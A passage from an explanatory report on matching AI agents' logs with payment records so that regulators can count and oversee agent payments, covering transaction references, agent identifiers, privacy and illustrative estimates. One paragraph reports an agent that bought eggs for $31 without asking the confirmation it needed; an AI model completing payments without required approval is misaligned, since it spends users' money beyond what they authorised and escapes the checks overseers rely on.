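Each step needs a key, meaning a piece of information that appears in two records and shows that they concern the same thing.

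| Key | What it can connect | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Package name | A registry entry and an installed server | Impostors copy names, and private servers have no entry |
| Tool name | A registry entry and a call in a log | Unrelated servers can both call a tool `send_payment` |
| Account | A call and a customer, or a payment and a payer | Staff and agents may share one account |
| Time | A call and a payment | Delays, repeated attempts and busy periods |
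| Agent identifier | A payment and the agent that ordered it | Many agents have none, and different schemes don't fit together |
| Transaction reference | A call's result and an entry in the payment ledger | The company holding the log may not have received or kept it |

The transaction reference is the best of these. If the payment service gives the printer's payment a unique number and the server passes it back to the agent, the product's log and the ledger both contain that number, so their entries can be matched without guesswork. But a server might return only "payment succeeded" or invent its own reference. A model provider would see the number only if the product sent the tool's result back to the model.

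Without a reference, a monitor has to match payments by time and amount. If a service handles 600 payments a minute and its clock could be up to a minute ahead of or behind the agent's, the agent's payment could be any of about 1,200. Only one of those is likely to be for £1,840, so the amount would identify the printer's payment. But if the agent was renewing a £9.99 subscription and 1% of payments were for that amount, there would be about 12 candidates.

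Payments don't always follow calls promptly. If a firm holds payments until a manager releases them, a call on Monday could lead to a transfer on Friday.

Repeated attempts are another difficulty. In the blog post *Agentic commerce and the battleground for new payments infrastructure*, Munday (2026), a Bank of England employee, points out that payment systems are built to give the same result for the same input, whereas an agent may phrase a request differently or retry a transaction in unexpected ways. Suppose the bookkeeper's agent requests the printer's payment at 10:02, gets no reply and tries again at 10:03. The two calls will result in one payment if the payment service recognises the duplicate, and two if it doesn't. A monitor who matched records by time and amount and discarded apparent repeats could delete the evidence of a double payment.

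Matching agent logs with payment records is worthwhile because some failures can't be identified from either record alone. Denton (2025), in *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?*, describes a journalist whose OpenAI agent spent $31 on a dozen eggs without asking for confirmation. The card company's record would have shown an ordinary grocery order. The agent's log would have shown that nobody approved the purchase, but only the card company could confirm the payment. With both records, a monitor could count how often agents complete payments without a required approval.

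### Agent identifiers and privacy

Payment records ordinarily lack a key for matching them with other records of agent activity. The agent identifiers that Chan and colleagues proposed would provide one. An identifier might indicate only that an agent ordered the payment, or it might name the product or point to the particular session in which the bookkeeper typed "pay this invoice". A yes-or-no mark would be enough to count agent payments, but an investigator would need a link to the session to learn why the agent paid a forged bill.

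Visa and Mastercard each have their own identity scheme for agents, and users of the Ethereum blockchain have developed another, called ERC-8004. Munday reports that these schemes are inconsistent with each other. If the bookkeeper's agent paid the printer by card and a translator in cryptocurrency, the payments might carry two unrelated identifiers, and a monitor could count one agent as two.

Denton, who also works at the Bank and was writing in a personal capacity, suggests requiring people to register wallets that agents control. Every payment from a registered wallet would then count as an agent's payment, without a new label on each one. Registration works less well for a business account that a bookkeeper and an agent share. It also depends on people registering. An agent could use an unregistered cryptocurrency wallet, although Denton argues that authorities could still watch the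 exchanges where people convert cryptocurrency into ordinary money.

The FCA said in October 2026 that it would develop a framework for agents in finance. PYMNTS's *UK’s FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026) reports that the framework will cover agents' identity, delegated authority, accountability and execution. Delegated authority matters because an identifier shows which agent paid but not whether it had permission. A record that the bookkeeper's agent could spend up to £2,000 on existing suppliers would let a bank check the £1,840 payment against the limit. The FCA has only announced a plan, so it is too early to know whether firms will have to keep such a record.

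The privacy risk depends mainly on how long an identifier lasts and who can see it. If a personal assistant uses one permanent identifier to pay a pharmacy, a therapist and a political party, each recipient learns about one payment. But anyone who obtained all three sets of records could join them and build a detailed picture of the user, even if no record contained a name.

The agent could instead use a new identifier for every payment, which only the product's maker could trace back to the session. The three recipients could then no longer combine their records, but a monitor would need the maker's help to link any payments, and the maker would hold a complete list of what its users' agents buy. Banks already know who their customers are and whom they pay, so a mark showing only that an agent was involved would reveal much less than a permanent identifier visible to every shop.

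None of these designs detects payments by an agent that uses the bookkeeper's own browser without identifying itself, or payments whose label a criminal has removed. A count of marked payments is therefore a minimum for the number of agent payments, provided nobody marks human payments as an agent's by mistake.

### An estimate from one provider's log

The following figures are invented, but the calculation shows how much a monitor could learn from a single log. A model provider finds 2,000 payment calls in one week. It believes it handles between 20% and 40% of all agent traffic. To estimate the total, the monitor divides the calls by the provider's share:

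2,000 ÷ 0.40 = 5,000

2,000 ÷ 0.20 = 10,000

So if the provider's customers are typical, agents make between 5,000 and 10,000 payment calls a week. Some of these calls may be simulations, which Anthropic could not separate from real actions in its own data. If anywhere from none to half of them are simulated, agents make between 2,500 and 10,000 real payment calls a week.

The range of 2,500 to 10,000 combines the most extreme values that the monitor considers plausible, so it is not a statistical margin of error. It also depends on the assumption about typical customers, which could easily be wrong. If agents on other companies' models make payment calls half as often, relative to their traffic, the total before removing simulations would be 3,500 to 6,000. If they make them twice as often, it would be 8,000 to 18,000. Allowing for these possibilities and for the simulations widens the range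 to between 1,750 and 18,000.

The provider also has to measure its share in suitable units. A provider with many programming customers might process 40% of all tokens but only 10% of tool calls. If tool calls are the right unit, dividing by the token share would give an estimate that is a quarter of the correct figure.

### More registry data or more payment data

Searching more registries would not narrow the range. The whole range comes from two unknowns, the provider's share of traffic and the proportion of simulated calls, and finding another 300 payment servers would not change either. The new servers might reveal tool names that the provider hadn't searched for. If searching for those names turned up another 200 calls in its log, the range would become 2,750 to 11,000. The estimate would be more accurate in that it included the missed calls, but its range would be wider.

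Payment records can reduce both unknowns. To account for simulations, the provider could draw 400 of its payment calls at random and ask payment companies to look for matching transactions. If they found 300, about 75% of the calls led to a payment, give or take roughly four percentage points of sampling error. The range would narrow to about 3,550–7,900 (71% of 5,000 and 79% of 10,000).

This new range describes completed payments instead of calls, since the other 100 calls could include refused payments, failed attempts and simulations. It would be too low if the payment companies missed some matches. Completed payments are more useful to a central bank than calls.

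The monitor could then replace the guess about traffic. Suppose payment companies found 4,800 payments that week with a mark showing that an agent had ordered them. The provider's 2,000 calls led to about 1,500 payments, and 1,200 of those, or 80%, had the mark. If the same share of everyone else's payments had it, the total is 4,800 ÷ 0.8, or 6,000. This is the same capture-recapture method that gave an estimate for public MCP servers.

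This estimate has the same weakness as before, because one provider's payments may be easier to find than another's. If the marks identified only 60% of payments from other providers' agents, the total would be 7,500. A monitor can investigate this by repeating the comparison with a second provider, but adding more registry entries would not help.

A small trial could test the method before anyone builds a national system. The FCA's chief data officer told a parliamentary committee in October that applications to its AI Lab and testing programme had risen by roughly 50% in a year and included several agentic payment pilots, according to Legal 500. The FCA could ask firms in such pilots to keep both the agent's log and the payment reference, then measure how often each key produces the right match. Pilot firms would probably keep better records than most, so the results could overstate how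 well the method would work at a typical firm.

### Why the logs can't simply be added

Suppose the model provider logged 2,000 calls in a week, and the company that runs a popular payment server reported receiving 1,800 that same week. Adding the two figures gives 3,800, but this total counts twice any call that both companies recorded.

Without a shared key, the number of different calls could be from 2,000, if the provider's log contains everything the server received, to 3,800, if the two logs have nothing in common. If a transaction reference shows that 1,000 calls appear in both, the total is 2,800. Matching by time instead would bring back some uncertainty, because some pairs could be coincidences. If 200 of the 1,000 pairs were, the correct total would be 3,000.

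The monitor couldn't get a better estimate of the total by dividing the 2,800 calls by the provider's 20% to 40% share, because 800 of those calls came from agents using other companies' models. At least 2,800 payment calls took place, so the total number of calls can't be 2,500, although the number of real payments could be.

Matched records also include the time of each payment, which weekly totals leave out. If 3,000 of the week's 6,000 payments left the same bank within ten minutes, the Bank of England would care far more about that surge than about the exact total.
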